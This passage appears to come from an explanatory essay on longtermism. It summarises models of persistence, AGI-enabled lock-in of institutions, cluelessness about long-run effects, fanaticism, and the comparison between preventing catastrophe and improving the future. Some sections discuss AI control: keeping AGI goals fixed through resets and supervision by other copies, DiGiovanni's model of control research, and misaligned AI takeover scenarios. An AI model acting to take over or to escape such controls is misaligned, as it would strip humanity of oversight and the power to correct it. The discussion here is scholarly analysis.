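The amount by which the work raises humanity's chance of surviving the next thousand years is p, and the value of each year after that is v. The benchmark is again $1 million of public health spending, worth 10,000 years of healthy life. Tarsney sets p very low by supposing that humanity could raise its chance of survival by one percentage point if everyone worked on nothing else for a thousand years. Since $1 million buys two trillionths of that labour, p is 2 × 10^−14. He sets v at six billion years of healthy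 life. If r is 1 in 10,000, $1 million of work against extinction is worth only 1.2 years of healthy life.

In his space settlement model, the average star supports 300 million people. The number of settled stars grows roughly with the cube of time, and this growth can outweigh fading for a very long time. The table shows the value of the work against extinction as a multiple of the value of the public health spending.

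| Cancelling events per year | Humanity stays in the solar system | Humanity settles the stars |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.00001 | 0.0003 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0001 | 3.3 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.001 | 33,000 |
| 1 in a million | 0.01 | 47 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 1.2 | 450 billion |

The threshold for r is about 1.35 in 10,000 with space settlement. Without it, the threshold falls to about 1.2 in 100 million, which Tarsney considers extremely demanding.

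The threshold is much easier to meet if the money achieves more. Greaves and MacAskill's figures for AI work imply that $1 million lowers the risk of catastrophe by one in 100 million, which is 500,000 times Tarsney's p. Even without space settlement, the work would then beat public health whenever r was below 0.6% a year, provided nothing else would destroy humanity in the next thousand years. The case for lasting effects therefore doesn't require space settlement, but without it the case depends heavily on how much the work achieves.

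Uncertainty about r also favours longtermism, because the payoff is very large if r is low. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that humanity will settle the stars and, if it does, a 1 in 1,000 chance that r is one in a million or less. Those two chances alone make work to prevent extinction 47 times as valuable as public health. Tarsney then adds a 1% chance that settlers travel at 80% of the speed of light or faster, and a one in a million chance that they use the full energy of stars to run happy digital minds. This makes the work at least 160 billion times as valuable as public health.

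Tarsney is uneasy about this result because most of the work's value could depend on a combination of events with a joint probability of 10^−18 or less, including the tiny chance that the money makes any difference. Letting such small probabilities determine what to do is often called fanaticism, and philosophers disagree about whether it is a mistake. He concludes that the problem of prediction is not a decisive objection to longtermism for people who maximise expected value, though anyone who rejects fanaticism may still have a reason to resist longtermism.

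Tarsney also suspects that reforming institutions and values has a higher r than preventing extinction. Later generations can undo a reform, or make it themselves if today's reformers fail.

### How AGI could preserve institutions and values

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill agrees that civilisation has constantly changed but denies that this shows it always will, since a roulette ball also moves unpredictably until it settles into a slot. People who wanted to control the future have failed partly because they died and could not determine what their successors would value. Rebels, foreign enemies and new technologies also upset their plans. MacAskill thinks advanced AI could remove each of these obstacles.

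A government that wanted to keep a constitution forever could train an AGI to understand and enforce it, then put police and military AI systems under its authority. The government could store copies of the AGI in many places and periodically restart the original to check whether the working systems still had the same goals. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the US Constitution means instead of leaving the question to the Supreme Court. Two rival countries could use the same method to enforce a treaty, provided each could check the other's AI systems.

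*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) examines whether such an institution could last. Preserving the information is the easy part. If three copies of a file each have an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of an error at a given point, the majority will be wrong there about three times in a million. With five copies, the chance is one in 100 million. A stored mind also preserves much more than a text does. Nobody can ask the Bible's writers about a technology they never imagined, but an AGI that had learned the founders' values in detail could judge new cases.

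Keeping the AGI's goals fixed is harder, because it has to go on learning, and learning might change them. Finnveden and colleagues suggest resetting systems often and having copies that have learned less supervise those that have learned more. For important decisions, the institution could give several copies the same facts in different orders and compare their judgements. If the risk of change still seemed too high, the institution could forbid some kinds of philosophy or stop technological progress altogether.

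They also think an institution that already dominated the world could defend itself against everyone on Earth, if necessary by assigning an AI to watch each person. Leaving aside alien civilisations, they consider it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years. They are less sure about alignment and changing goals than about storage and defence. Their conclusion also covers only what is feasible, and they say little about how likely anyone is to do it.

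A ruler might avoid dying of old age if medicine stopped ageing, or might survive as a digital copy. MacAskill imagines Stalin in the 1950s copying his mind and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with the copies. Longer lives would also give rulers a selfish reason to secure their power, because they could enjoy it for much longer.

**Designed successors.** Moral views have changed partly because children do not reliably adopt their parents' values. The makers of AI systems could choose the systems' goals, and people might eventually be able to do the same with their biological children. A dictator would not need to spy on citizens who were designed to be loyal. Even without a dictator, a society might give all its successors the moral views that were popular at the time. MacAskill thinks people might also alter their own minds to make a religious or political belief unshakeable.

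At technological maturity, society would have discovered essentially every technology it could, so new inventions would no longer upset the existing order. Advanced AI would also help rulers predict disasters and avoid mistakes.

**Worldwide concentration of power.** A world government or a single dominant country would have no foreign rivals to force it to change. It could still choose to reform, but a dictator would have little need to listen to opposing arguments. MacAskill adds that people who become dictators are more likely than others to be sadistic or psychopathic.

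**Defence that beats attack.** Several powers could also divide the world, or the galaxy, permanently if none of them could conquer another. Castles and trenches gave defenders a temporary advantage, but an advantage that still held at technological maturity might never end. If star systems are easy to defend, whoever claims them first may keep them indefinitely. MacAskill thinks the race to claim them could begin soon after an intelligence explosion, because minutes or hours of the sun's total energy output would probably be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the galaxy.

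Rulers would not need all of these technologies at once. A government that could secure its power for ten years might use that time to secure the next twenty, and then the next forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If the government had a 10% chance of failing at each stage, it would still have a 12% chance of completing twenty stages, which would take about ten million years. This assumes that each success lets it plan twice as far ahead, and nobody has yet seen a government do that repeatedly.

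Finnveden and colleagues also argue that a society with some fixed yearly chance of entering a permanent state will eventually enter one. At 0.1% a year, the chance of entering one within a thousand years is about 63%. The argument is not a reason to expect a permanent state soon, and it works only if such states exist.

MacAskill estimates that the variance in the future's value, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes differ, will fall by about a third this century. He expects most of that fall to come from events other than human extinction or AI takeover. This is his own judgement, not the result of a model. Holden Karnofsky has argued that this may be the most important century in history, but in Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”* he called lock-in one of the weakest points of his case and admitted that he had no detailed technical report to support it. *AGI and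 Lock-in* later supplied much of the missing detail, but its argument is still about systems that nobody has built.

### What past institutions suggest

Research on recent political history has found more persistence than the studies of bombed cities did. For *How long do policy changes matter*, the economist Zach Freitas-Groff collected more than 800 policies that US states had put to close referendums since 1900. He compared policies that narrowly passed with ones that narrowly failed, since chance largely decides such close votes. Passing a referendum raised a policy's chance of being in force 20, 40 or even 100 years later by more than 40 percentage points. He found similar persistence in laws passed by Congress and in referendums in other countries.

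The study measures both kinds of persistence that matter to Tarsney, because the gap would have disappeared if voters had soon repealed the winning policies or adopted the losing ones. So it is not true that political changes generally fade within a few decades. But a policy can stay in force after it has stopped making much difference to people's lives, and a century is very short compared with the periods in Tarsney's models. The US states also kept the same basic system of government throughout.

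Whole regimes have often been less durable. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years, and the Aztec empire lasted about a century before the Spanish and their local allies conquered it. In sixteenth-century England, Mary I ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass, and a few years later Elizabeth I outlawed it. But some attempts to control belief succeeded. The crusade that Pope Innocent III began in 1209 killed about 200,000 Cathars, members of an unorthodox Christian sect, and by 1350 their religion had vanished from Europe.

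MacAskill suggests that the American founders may turn out to have achieved something similar for liberal values, if the United States wins the race to superintelligence and builds those values into AI-run institutions. So far the values have lasted about 250 years in recognisable form. But such examples are easy to pick in hindsight, because people remember the constitutions that survived better than those that didn't.

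The historical evidence also suggests that no single mechanism would be enough. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg that found ending ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only about four more years. An unageing ruler would therefore gain little without a way to prevent coups, revolutions and invasions. Loyal AI soldiers could stop coups and revolutions but would not protect a country from a stronger rival. The economist Bryan Caplan, by contrast, thinks changes of leader were by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. Ending ageing might therefore make much more difference in regimes that were already secure against rebellion.

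### Whether rapid change would upset a new order

New technology has often overturned the powerful. Farming led to more hierarchical societies, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. Japan had almost completely suppressed guns until an American fleet arrived in 1853 and showed how dangerous it had become to go without them. If an intelligence explosion brings a century of new technology within a decade, any government that tries to entrench itself early will face many such shocks.

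The tools meant to preserve values could also cause upheaval. A commenter on MacAskill's summary of his argument, *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, objects that self-modification and the design of new beings would make society less stable. People who can choose their beliefs precisely can change them quickly as well as make them permanent. Whether the technology makes values more or less stable probably depends on whether many people control it or only a few.

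Finnveden and colleagues reply that new technology upsets an existing order mainly when rivals are close enough in strength for a small advantage to matter. A coalition that already controls most of the world's AI systems would probably adopt any important invention before a weak opponent could use it. MacAskill adds that upheaval would give leaders strong reasons to set up surveillance and other means of keeping power, perhaps at first only to prevent disasters.

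Their reply is more convincing about the period after one group has become dominant than about the struggle before it. Before then, a government that stopped technological progress to protect its values would fall behind its rivals, so only a power that has already won can use the methods that offer the most stability. Rapid change is therefore a good reason to doubt that the first group to gain an advantage will keep it, but a weaker reason to doubt that some group will eventually gain a lasting one.

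To have lasting effects, a law or norm adopted today needs to survive unaided only until AI systems can preserve it, not for millions of years, but the people in charge at that point must also choose to keep it. If AGI arrives within a decade or two, the required survival time is well within the range that Freitas-Groff measured for ordinary policies. It is much less certain that the people in charge would keep the law or norm. For instance, a rule about who may command military AI would have to constrain a government just as it was gaining the power to ignore the rule.

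## Deciding when consequences cannot be foreseen

A rule about who may command military AI could last for centuries and still do more harm than good, for instance by weakening the governments that obey it relative to rivals that don't. People who are clueless about a rule's long-run effects can't even assume that those effects cancel in expectation, as they could if the effects washed out.

### Simple and complex cluelessness

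Nearly every action changes the distant future in ways nobody can trace. Greaves, in *Cluelessness*, imagines someone stopping to help an old lady across the road. The delay shifts other people's journeys by a few seconds. Some of those people conceive a child that day, and because the timing has changed, it is a different child than they would otherwise have had. Everything that child does is then a consequence of the good deed. Such effects do not fade over time, and they are unlikely to cancel out exactly. If a million independent effects each add or subtract one unit of value at random, the total will be about 800 units away from zero on average.

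Nobody can therefore be much more than 50% confident that helping her will turn out for the best. But someone who goes by expected value can still decide. For every way that helping her could lead to a murderous dictator in the twenty-second century, there is an equally plausible way that walking past could. These possibilities cancel out in expectation, so the choice depends on the foreseeable benefit. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness.

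Greaves's reasoning relies on the principle of indifference, which gives possibilities equal probabilities when the evidence favours none of them. Without restrictions, the principle contradicts itself. If all you know about a book is that its cover has a single colour, the chance that it is red could be one in two (red or not red) or one in ten (if you count ten colours). She thinks some restricted version must be true, because medical statistics depend on similar reasoning.

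Complex cluelessness arises when people have specific reasons to expect one option's unforeseen effects to be better, different reasons to expect the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's example is bednets, which charity evaluators judge mainly by how many young children they save from malaria. Saving children also changes population size, which might do good or harm on a larger scale, and foreign-funded health care might make governments less likely to provide their own. Because these considerations are not symmetric, the principle of indifference does not apply. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than Greaves believes.

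### When no option is best

One way to describe complex cluelessness is to replace single probabilities with ranges. Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025) do this in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, using Mogensen's example of a donor choosing between bednets and a charity that grants wishes to seriously ill children. In their invented numbers, the future is worth −100 if the world's resources run out and 50 if they don't. Bednets may make resources more likely to run out by increasing the population.

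| | Bednets | Wishes |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit to the child | 10 | 1 |
| Chance that resources run out | 30% to 80% | 30% |
| Expected value of the future | −70 to 5 | 5 |
| Total | −60 to 15 | 6 |

Bednets are better if they leave the chance of running out below 36%, and worse if they raise it above that. If the evidence does not favour any number within the range, neither option is better overall. Under the rule Kollin and colleagues adopt, an option is permissible unless some alternative is better across the whole range, so the donor may choose either.

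This is different from a tie, which any small bonus would break. If the bednets' benefit to the child doubled from 10 to 20, their total would be between −50 and 25, and the donor still could not say which charity was better.

Greaves also considers a stricter rule, on which an option is wrong if another is better on any probability in the range, so both donations would be wrong. She prefers to say that it is indeterminate which options are permissible, because this best explains why such choices feel so uncomfortable. But she is not sure how serious the problem is, since choosing a degree or deciding whether to have children has the same structure, and most people make these choices without much distress.

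Greaves and MacAskill doubt that using a range of estimates would undermine their case for AI work, because they do not think any reasonable range would include a figure as low as 0.001 lives saved per $100. Kollin and colleagues reply that this is too confident, given how little anyone knows about the far future and how present actions affect it.

### Outcomes nobody has thought of

DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, goes further. He argues that people are unaware of too many possible outcomes for impartial altruism to guide action at all. By impartial altruism he means trying to do the most good for everyone, however distant in space or time. In a later summary of the argument, DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, sets out three premises:

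- To prefer one action to another on impartial grounds, people need reason to expect that an idealised version of themselves, able to add up all the consequences, would give it the higher expected value.
- If they understand the consequences too coarsely, they have no such reason.
- They do understand the total consequences of every action that coarsely.

Impartial altruism therefore gives nobody a reason to prefer one action to another. People can still follow other values, such as honesty and compassion, so DiGiovanni does not conclude that nothing matters.

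Unawareness takes two forms. Some outcomes have not occurred to anyone, and people can describe others only in broad terms. For example, "misaligned superintelligence takes over" covers both a universe full of paperclips and one in which AIs leave humans 1% of everything within reach.

People cannot assume that the outcomes they have missed resemble the ones they know, because they tend to find ideas through their own interests, their friends and what they happen to read. DiGiovanni argues that they also cannot assume the missing outcomes cancel out. For example, someone who campaigns for the welfare of digital minds might learn that public sympathy for AIs could make an AI takeover easier. This discovery should change their view of what else they may have missed, but it is very unclear by how much.

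The third premise is extremely broad. It implies, for instance, that impartial altruism gives no reason to prefer spending money on asteroid detection to burning it. A critic can accept much of what DiGiovanni says about AI and still find that hard to believe.

### How AI control could help or harm

DiGiovanni's main example is AI control, which is research on preventing AI systems from doing damage even if they are misaligned. The table lists some ways he thinks it could affect the far future.

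| How it could help | How it could harm |
|---|---|
| It prevents AIs from permanently disempowering humanity | It makes AI companies complacent about misalignment |
| It leaves the future to relatively benevolent people | It leaves the future to people whose values are worse than the AIs' |
| It inspires others to work on safety | It draws people away from more useful safety work |
| | It speeds up the development of more powerful AI |
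| | It affects the race between AI developers in a way that leads to war with new weapons |

He then builds a model with four possible futures, run by misaligned AIs, benevolent humans, malevolent humans or "other", which covers everything else. The value of AI control is the change it makes to each future's probability, multiplied by that future's value and added up. In one version, control work makes these changes:

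- AI-run future: 2 percentage points less likely, value 0.7
- benevolent human future: 1 point more likely, value 2
- malevolent human future: 0.1 points more likely, value −0.2
- other: 0.9 points more likely, value 0

The total is −0.014 + 0.02 − 0.0002 + 0, or about +0.0058, so the work does good. If the benevolent human future is worth only 0.2, the total becomes −0.0122. The table shows this and two other pairs of estimates.

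| What changes | Net value before | Net value after |
|---|---|---|
| A benevolent human future is worth 0.2 instead of 2 | +0.0058 | −0.0122 |
| The work makes an AI takeover 0.5 points more likely instead of 0.5 points less likely, and "other" loses 2 points instead of 1 | +0.0005 | −0.0045 |
| Of the 0.2 points taken from AI takeover, 0.04 go to benevolent humans and the rest to "other", instead of all going to benevolent humans | +0.0010 | −0.0003 |

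DiGiovanni says that he made up the numbers, and that his point is that nobody has grounds for more precise ones. He answers the objection that his ranges are also arbitrary by saying that a single number would be even more arbitrary.

The model shows how the work could be harmful, but not that harm is anywhere near as likely as benefit. Under his rule, though, one pessimistic estimate within the range is enough to prevent a judgement in favour of the work, however many estimates are positive. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on which estimates belong in the range. Researchers could test some of them, for example by investigating whether control methods make companies complacent, but they have no comparable way to find out how good a civilisation run by AIs would be.

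### Reasons to act anyway

People who work to prevent extinction need to think that the future is worth having on balance and that their work makes extinction less likely, but they do not need to forecast everything that would happen afterwards. Kollin and colleagues, citing the philosopher Simon Friederich, question whether people can know that their work makes extinction less likely. Cutting nuclear arsenals could weaken deterrence, and research meant to prevent pandemics could help someone build a biological weapon. These examples show that such work can backfire, but they give little reason to think that it usually does.

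The reply works better for asteroids than for AI because, as Barnett points out, AIs could continue civilisation without humans. Anyone judging whether to prevent an AI takeover therefore has to compare two possible civilisations, and this comparison changes the sign in DiGiovanni's first pair of estimates. The reply would work just as well for AI if the AIs would feel nothing, or would destroy themselves along with everyone else.

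Another reply is that keeping options open is good on most moral views, because people can choose better later, when they know more. This favours work against irreversible outcomes, such as an AI takeover or a permanent dictatorship, over work to spread a particular set of values. DiGiovanni objects that waiting and learning may not help. A donor might eventually find an action that is clearly better than doing nothing, but still not know whether it is better than what they would have done without the extra thought. Keeping options open also does little good if the people who have them later don't use them well. Still, a reversible choice has an advantage over an irreversible one, provided that waiting does not itself let something irreversible happen.

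**Single best guesses.** The most direct reply is to reject ranges of probabilities. On the orthodox Bayesian view, a rational person assigns each possibility a single probability, however weak the evidence, and then maximises expected value. Greaves accepts that this may be right. Defenders add that precise probabilities lead to better decisions in practice, and that even intuitions slightly better than chance would be enough to favour one option. DiGiovanni answers that nobody has direct evidence that intuitions about total consequences are better than chance. A good record on short-term forecasts is weak evidence that they are, and it is unclear how to weigh it against biases in which possibilities occur to people.

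He does trust best guesses about simpler problems, as long as the answer does not depend on arbitrary choices about how to fill in missing details. Jim Buhler objects in *The Train to Arbitraryland* that it is unclear when a problem becomes too complicated for a best guess. For example, a government deciding whether to go to war has to make many arbitrary assumptions, but few people would tell it to ignore the likely consequences. On the best-guess view, we can still calculate whether an AI preparation project does good, but two careful people with the same evidence can reach opposite conclusions, and both may be rational.

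**Better rules for ranges.** Other critics accept ranges of probabilities but dispute what follows from them. In August 2026 Elliott Thornley won a competition for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument (Aldred and Tremlett 2026, *Results*). He argues that even people who use ranges can rule out some actions. Suppose one option saves 45 lives for certain, another saves 100 if some claim is true, and a third saves 100 if it is false. If nobody has any idea how likely the claim is, neither gamble is better than the certain option across the whole range. But tossing a fair coin to choose between the gambles saves 50 lives in expectation, more than the certain option, whatever the probability of the claim. Thornley concludes that people should avoid options that are not best on any probability in the range, and choose one that is uniquely best on at least one of those probabilities.

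Jesse Clifton, one of the judges, replied that being best on one estimate is weak support for an action, because the same action may be terrible on another. For example, Thornley's rule would allow someone either to leave an AI company to campaign for a pause or to stay and make the company safer, if each option were best on some estimate.

Magnus Vinding, who shared second place, proposes degrees of preference. One version compares the midpoints of the ranges, so that a single extreme estimate cannot prevent every judgement. In the donation example, this favours the wish charity, because the midpoint for bednets is −22.5. That result depends entirely on the ends of an invented range. If the highest chance of running out of resources were 40% instead of 80%, the midpoint for bednets would be 7.5, and the method would favour them instead. The judges found the winning essays interesting but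 did not award a larger prize of up to $50,000 for an outstanding response.

**Setting some effects aside.** Anyone who accepts the argument needs another way to choose. Kollin, DiGiovanni and colleagues propose bracketing, which means setting aside the people for whom we can't tell which option is better and deciding on behalf of the rest. In the donation example, this removes future generations and leaves a benefit of 10 from bednets compared with 1 from granting a wish. They conclude that bracketing generally favours helping people in the near term.

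Bracketing has problems too. It can rank A above B, B above C and C above A. If people apply it one beneficiary at a time, it can also favour an option that is worse than another whatever happens, so its proponents prefer to apply it to the largest groups of beneficiaries for which they can judge the effects. The result also depends on how one divides up the effects. For example, a donor could count a project's effect on the chance of one catastrophe and set aside everything else.

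Even so, bracketing does not necessarily rule out AI preparation. If advanced AI could kill people within a decade, preventing that would benefit people alive now, including those whom bednets protect. Work on AI control might still harm them, but a donor would no longer need to compare human and AI civilisations.

### Tiny probabilities of vast value

Fanaticism is a separate worry about expected value, and it arises even when people know the probabilities exactly. Suppose a donor can either save 1,000 lives for certain or take a one in 10^15 chance of securing a future with 10^24 lives. The gamble saves a billion lives in expectation, a million times as many as the safe option, but it will almost certainly achieve nothing. If the chance were a billion times smaller, a future a billion times larger would make up for it. Whoever describes the largest possible payoff can therefore determine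 the decision. The table gives four responses.

| Response | What happens to the gamble | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the result | It wins | Decisions depend on probabilities too small to estimate reliably |
| Ignore chances below one in a billion | It is worth nothing | Many ignored chances can add up to a likely or even certain outcome |
| Put a ceiling on value, at 10^12 lives | It is worth 0.001 lives | Once a future reaches the ceiling, further happy lives add nothing |
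| Assume that the chance of affecting N lives starts at one in N | It is worth one life | Good evidence can bring the problem back |

Ignoring small chances can mean rejecting an option that is certain to be better. For example, a lottery might have ten billion equally likely tickets, each of which saves a different number of lives, but never fewer than 1,000. A simple version of the rule ignores any result with a chance below one in a billion, so it ignores every result of this lottery and ranks the lottery below saving one life for certain. More careful versions group similar results together, but Kollin and colleagues note that variants of this approach can still favour options that are worse whatever happens, or produce rankings that go in a circle.

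A ceiling on value avoids such extreme gambles only if it is low enough, and it has the drawbacks that Wilkinson identified. Someone who also sets a floor on how bad outcomes can get must accept that, near the floor, it hardly matters whether another trillion people suffer. Another option is to keep expected value and assume that larger payoffs are proportionally less likely. But if evidence then makes the claim of a large payoff a million times more likely, the gamble is worth a million lives in expectation and is again the better choice.

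None of these proposals solves the problem of cluelessness. In DiGiovanni's example, the effects that cannot be weighed have probabilities of up to 2%, which is far too large to ignore.

The case for AI preparation need not depend on tiny probabilities of vast value. In the 2023 survey, the median AI researcher put the chance of extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power at 5%. If every such outcome killed everyone, and $1 billion of careful spending averted 1% of AI catastrophes, as Greaves and MacAskill assume, that spending would save four million of the eight billion people now alive in expectation. The same money spent on bednets would save 250,000. This calculation counts no future people. It overstates the benefit if people would survive some of these outcomes, and bednets would save more lives if the money averted less than about 0.06% of AI catastrophes.

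On the same assumptions, one donor's $100 still has only a one in 20 billion chance of preventing a catastrophe. If ten million donors each ignored such a chance, they would together give up a one in 2,000 chance of saving everyone. The lottery tickets raise the same problem, and a threshold for ignoring small chances is more plausible if it applies to the donors' combined chance.

For people who think AI is much less dangerous, the worry about fanaticism is harder to avoid. If the risk is one in a million, near the bottom of the tournament forecasters' range, the same $1 billion would save only 80 present lives in expectation. It would do more good than bednets only if a catastrophe would destroy the equivalent of more than 25 trillion lives.

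## Choosing between preventing catastrophe and improving the future that follows

Most of the calculations so far estimate the value of making a catastrophe less likely, and take as given how good the future will be if humanity survives. But humanity could survive and still waste nearly all its opportunities. A donor who wants to help future generations has to decide how much to spend on reducing each risk.

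### Survival times quality

Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) compares the two in a simple model. It measures the value of the future by the difference that intelligent life from Earth makes to the universe. Extinction scores 0. The best feasible future scores 1, and "best feasible" means a future at the 99.99th percentile of possible outcomes. The expected value of the future is

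(chance of surviving this century × value if humanity survives) + (chance of not surviving × value if it doesn't)

In this model, humanity fails to survive if something happens by 2100 that almost guarantees a future whose value is within 0.1 percentage points of zero. A takeover by AI systems that spread through space and create nothing of value would count, even if they left some humans alive. This definition makes the second half of the sum roughly zero, which leaves surviving (S) multiplied by flourishing (F).

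Humanity would also have to survive the centuries after this one. Forethought assumes that nobody today can change the chance of that survival and that it is the same whichever project a donor funds, so it cancels out of the comparison. This assumption leaves out work that mainly affects later risk, such as a lasting treaty on new weapons.

MacAskill illustrates the model with S at 80% and F at 10%, figures he describes as close to his own views. The future is then worth 0.8 × 0.1, or 8%, of the best feasible one. Ending all risk of catastrophe would raise S to 100% and the future's value to 10%, a gain of 2 percentage points. Raising F to 100% without changing the risk would bring the value to 80%, a gain of 72 points, which is 36 times as much. Raising F from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as ending all the risk.

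The difference comes from how much room each factor has to grow. Increasing either one by a hundredth of its present size has the same effect on the product. But S can grow by only a quarter before it reaches its ceiling, whereas F can grow tenfold. In general, the ratio of the two gains is

S(1 − F) ÷ F(1 − S)

The table applies this formula to several pairs of estimates. The first two pairs are for people more pessimistic about survival than MacAskill, and the others come from his essay and its supplement.

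| S | F | Gain from ending all risk | Gain from perfecting the future | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 60% | 42% | 12% | 0.3 |
| 10% | 10% | 9% | 9% | 1 |
| 65% | 50% | 17.5% | 32.5% | 1.9 |
| 80% | 10% | 2% | 72% | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.25% | 90.25% | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.01% | 98.01% | 9,801 |

The ratio is above 1 whenever S is higher than F, so someone who puts F at 10% would have to put existential risk at more than 90% before survival became the larger problem. Beyond that, the ratio can be almost anything. (For the last pair, the supplement lists both gains from a 1% cut in each problem at a hundred times their true size, which does not affect the ratio.)

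The comparison also depends on what one holds equal. In MacAskill's example, raising F by one percentage point is worth 8 times as much as raising S by one percentage point, not 36 times. Forethought prefers to compare equal percentage cuts in each problem, because that fits the usual definition of scale. But a 1% cut in risk moves S from 80% to 80.2%, while a 1% cut in the shortfall from perfection moves F from 10% to 10.9%. Nothing in the model shows that these two changes require the same resources.

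Forethought judges that failing to flourish is a problem around 100 times the scale of failing to survive. It also judges that flourishing is more neglected but less tractable, and that these two differences roughly cancel out. Taken literally, these estimates would make work on flourishing about 100 times as valuable as work on survival. Forethought claims only that the two are at least "in the same ballpark", which is easier to defend because the estimates are so rough.

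The argument about neglect rests on what people already want. The US government values a statistical life at about $10 million, which implies that Americans would together pay more than $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1% chance that everyone in the country dies. As the danger becomes clearer, they will probably spend some of that money. Hardly anyone cares as much about whether distant galaxies are put to good use. Some parts of familiar problems are also neglected. For instance, many people work against autocracy, but very few work on preventing military coups that use AI.

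### What kind of world needs rescuing

So far the model treats S and F as independent, but a world that comes close to destroying itself is probably badly run in other ways. MacAskill credits this point to Phil Trammell, and Forethought works through an example with two equally likely states of the world.

| | Well-run world | Badly run world |
|---|---|---|
| Value if it survives (F) | 19% | 1% |
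| Risk of existential catastrophe | 2% | 38% |

The average F is 10% and the average risk is 20%, as in MacAskill's illustration. Now suppose someone's work prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. The chance that this took place in the badly run world is 38 ÷ (38 + 2), or 95%. The expected value of the rescued future is therefore 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 19%, which is only 1.9%. Preventing the catastrophe does about a fifth of the good that the average suggested. (Strictly, F should be an average over worlds that survive, which would make it 12% and the fall slightly larger.)

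The size of the fall depends on how much the two worlds differ. If the well-run world had an F of 15% and a risk of 15%, and the badly run one had an F of 5% and a risk of 25%, the averages would be the same but the rescued future would still be worth 8.75%. The example also assumes that the work is equally likely to stop any catastrophe, whichever world it occurs in. A project that removed the same number of percentage points of risk from both worlds would rescue a future worth 10% on average.

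Forethought gives one reason to adjust in the other direction. Nobody knows how much a given amount of computing could achieve with the best possible algorithms. If it could achieve a great deal, AI may become dangerous faster, but each unit of computing could also eventually support more value. Preventing an AI takeover would then be evidence that we live in a world with more to gain. Forethought finds this argument less convincing than the one about badly run worlds but calls the matter debatable.

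### If something else took humanity's place

Other intelligent life might settle the universe if humans went extinct. The Earth will stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years, and Forethought thinks it more likely than not that another species would develop a civilisation if only humans died out. It also thinks there is about an even chance that aliens would settle this part of the universe if no intelligent life from Earth did.

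Some catastrophes would do less damage to the long-run future if another species might build a civilisation after us. Suppose a pandemic killed every human but left a 60% chance of a later civilisation just as good as ours. For the long-run future, preventing that pandemic would be worth 40% of what it would be worth if there were no chance of a successor. It would matter just as much to the people the pandemic would have killed. This discount hardly applies to an AI takeover, because AI systems that controlled the Earth would probably prevent another species from building a civilisation.

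The possibility of aliens lowers F instead. If aliens would have used some of the same resources, we should count only the value humanity adds beyond what they would have created. This subtracts the same amount from an average future as from the best one, so the average future loses a larger share of its value. By Forethought's formula, if aliens would otherwise have used half of the resources available to humanity, an F of 10% falls to about 7.7%.

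Aliens also complicate the definition of survival. An AI that filled space with worthless structures might displace aliens who would have used it well, making the outcome worse than zero. Read literally, the definition would count that outcome as survival, and preventing an AI takeover would count as work on flourishing. To avoid winning the argument by relabelling, Forethought suggests using such a takeover as the baseline for measuring value.

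### Why a very good future might score low

The claim that F is around 10% is harder to accept than it may look. A future scores 10% if it is exactly as good as a gamble with a 10% chance of the best feasible future and a 90% chance of extinction. In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live wonderfully happy and free lives, war has ended and nature has recovered. Few people would swap this utopia for that gamble. They agree that their conclusion is unintuitive, but argue that even this utopia could fall far short of what is possible.

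The argument starts with the world today. A religious believer may think that most people follow the wrong faith, an opponent of abortion sees more than 70 million abortions a year, and anyone who cares about animals must consider the tens of billions living in misery on farms. From many moral points of view, then, the world has a single flaw serious enough to remove much of its value, and people living with such flaws have often failed to notice them.

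Wealth would not automatically prevent similar mistakes in the future, because some decisions have no option that is safe on every reasonable view. If people own digital minds as they own software today, the minds may live much worse lives than they could have. If digital minds get the vote instead, they may soon outnumber humans and decide how society runs. On views that give human values special importance, that would lose nearly all of the future's value. Happiness raises a similar dilemma. A future of machines in permanent bliss is close to ideal if only pleasant experience matters, but close to worthless if a good life also needs friendship, knowledge and freedom.

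MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the value of the future may be a product of many factors, so that a low score on any one of them makes the whole future much less valuable. Their toy model has five independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Each factor averages 0.5, but the average future is worth 0.5^5, or about 0.03. Three quarters of futures score below 0.034, while the best one in a thousand score at least 0.48. The best feasible future is defined by a stricter one-in-10,000 standard, which puts the benchmark at about 0.64 and F at about 5%.

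F is sensitive to the number of factors and to whether they are independent. It would be about 25% with two factors and below 1% with ten. If the five factors always rose and fell together, F would be about 17%, because a society that got one right would get them all right. Good institutions might produce something like that pattern, but the model gives no evidence about whether they would.

**How value adds up.** MacAskill and Moorhouse also sort moral views by how much they require for a future to be "mostly great", meaning that it achieves at least half the value of the best feasible one.

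| How value adds up | What a mostly great future requires |
|---|---|
| In proportion to resources, without limit | Most of the 20 billion galaxies within reach, nearly all put to the best possible use |
| Up to a ceiling on the value of the whole universe | Much the same, since humanity's part is so small that the ceiling hardly affects it |
| Up to a ceiling on what humanity adds, counting good and bad separately | Almost no suffering or other bad things anywhere |
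| Up to the same ceiling, after subtracting bad from good | Much less, so a wide range of futures qualify |

The third view is surprisingly strict. Suppose a happy civilisation around one star gets halfway to the ceiling on value. If good and bad count equally, misery around one star gets halfway to the corresponding floor. A civilisation that filled 10^22 stars with happy lives and one star with misery would then lose half its value.

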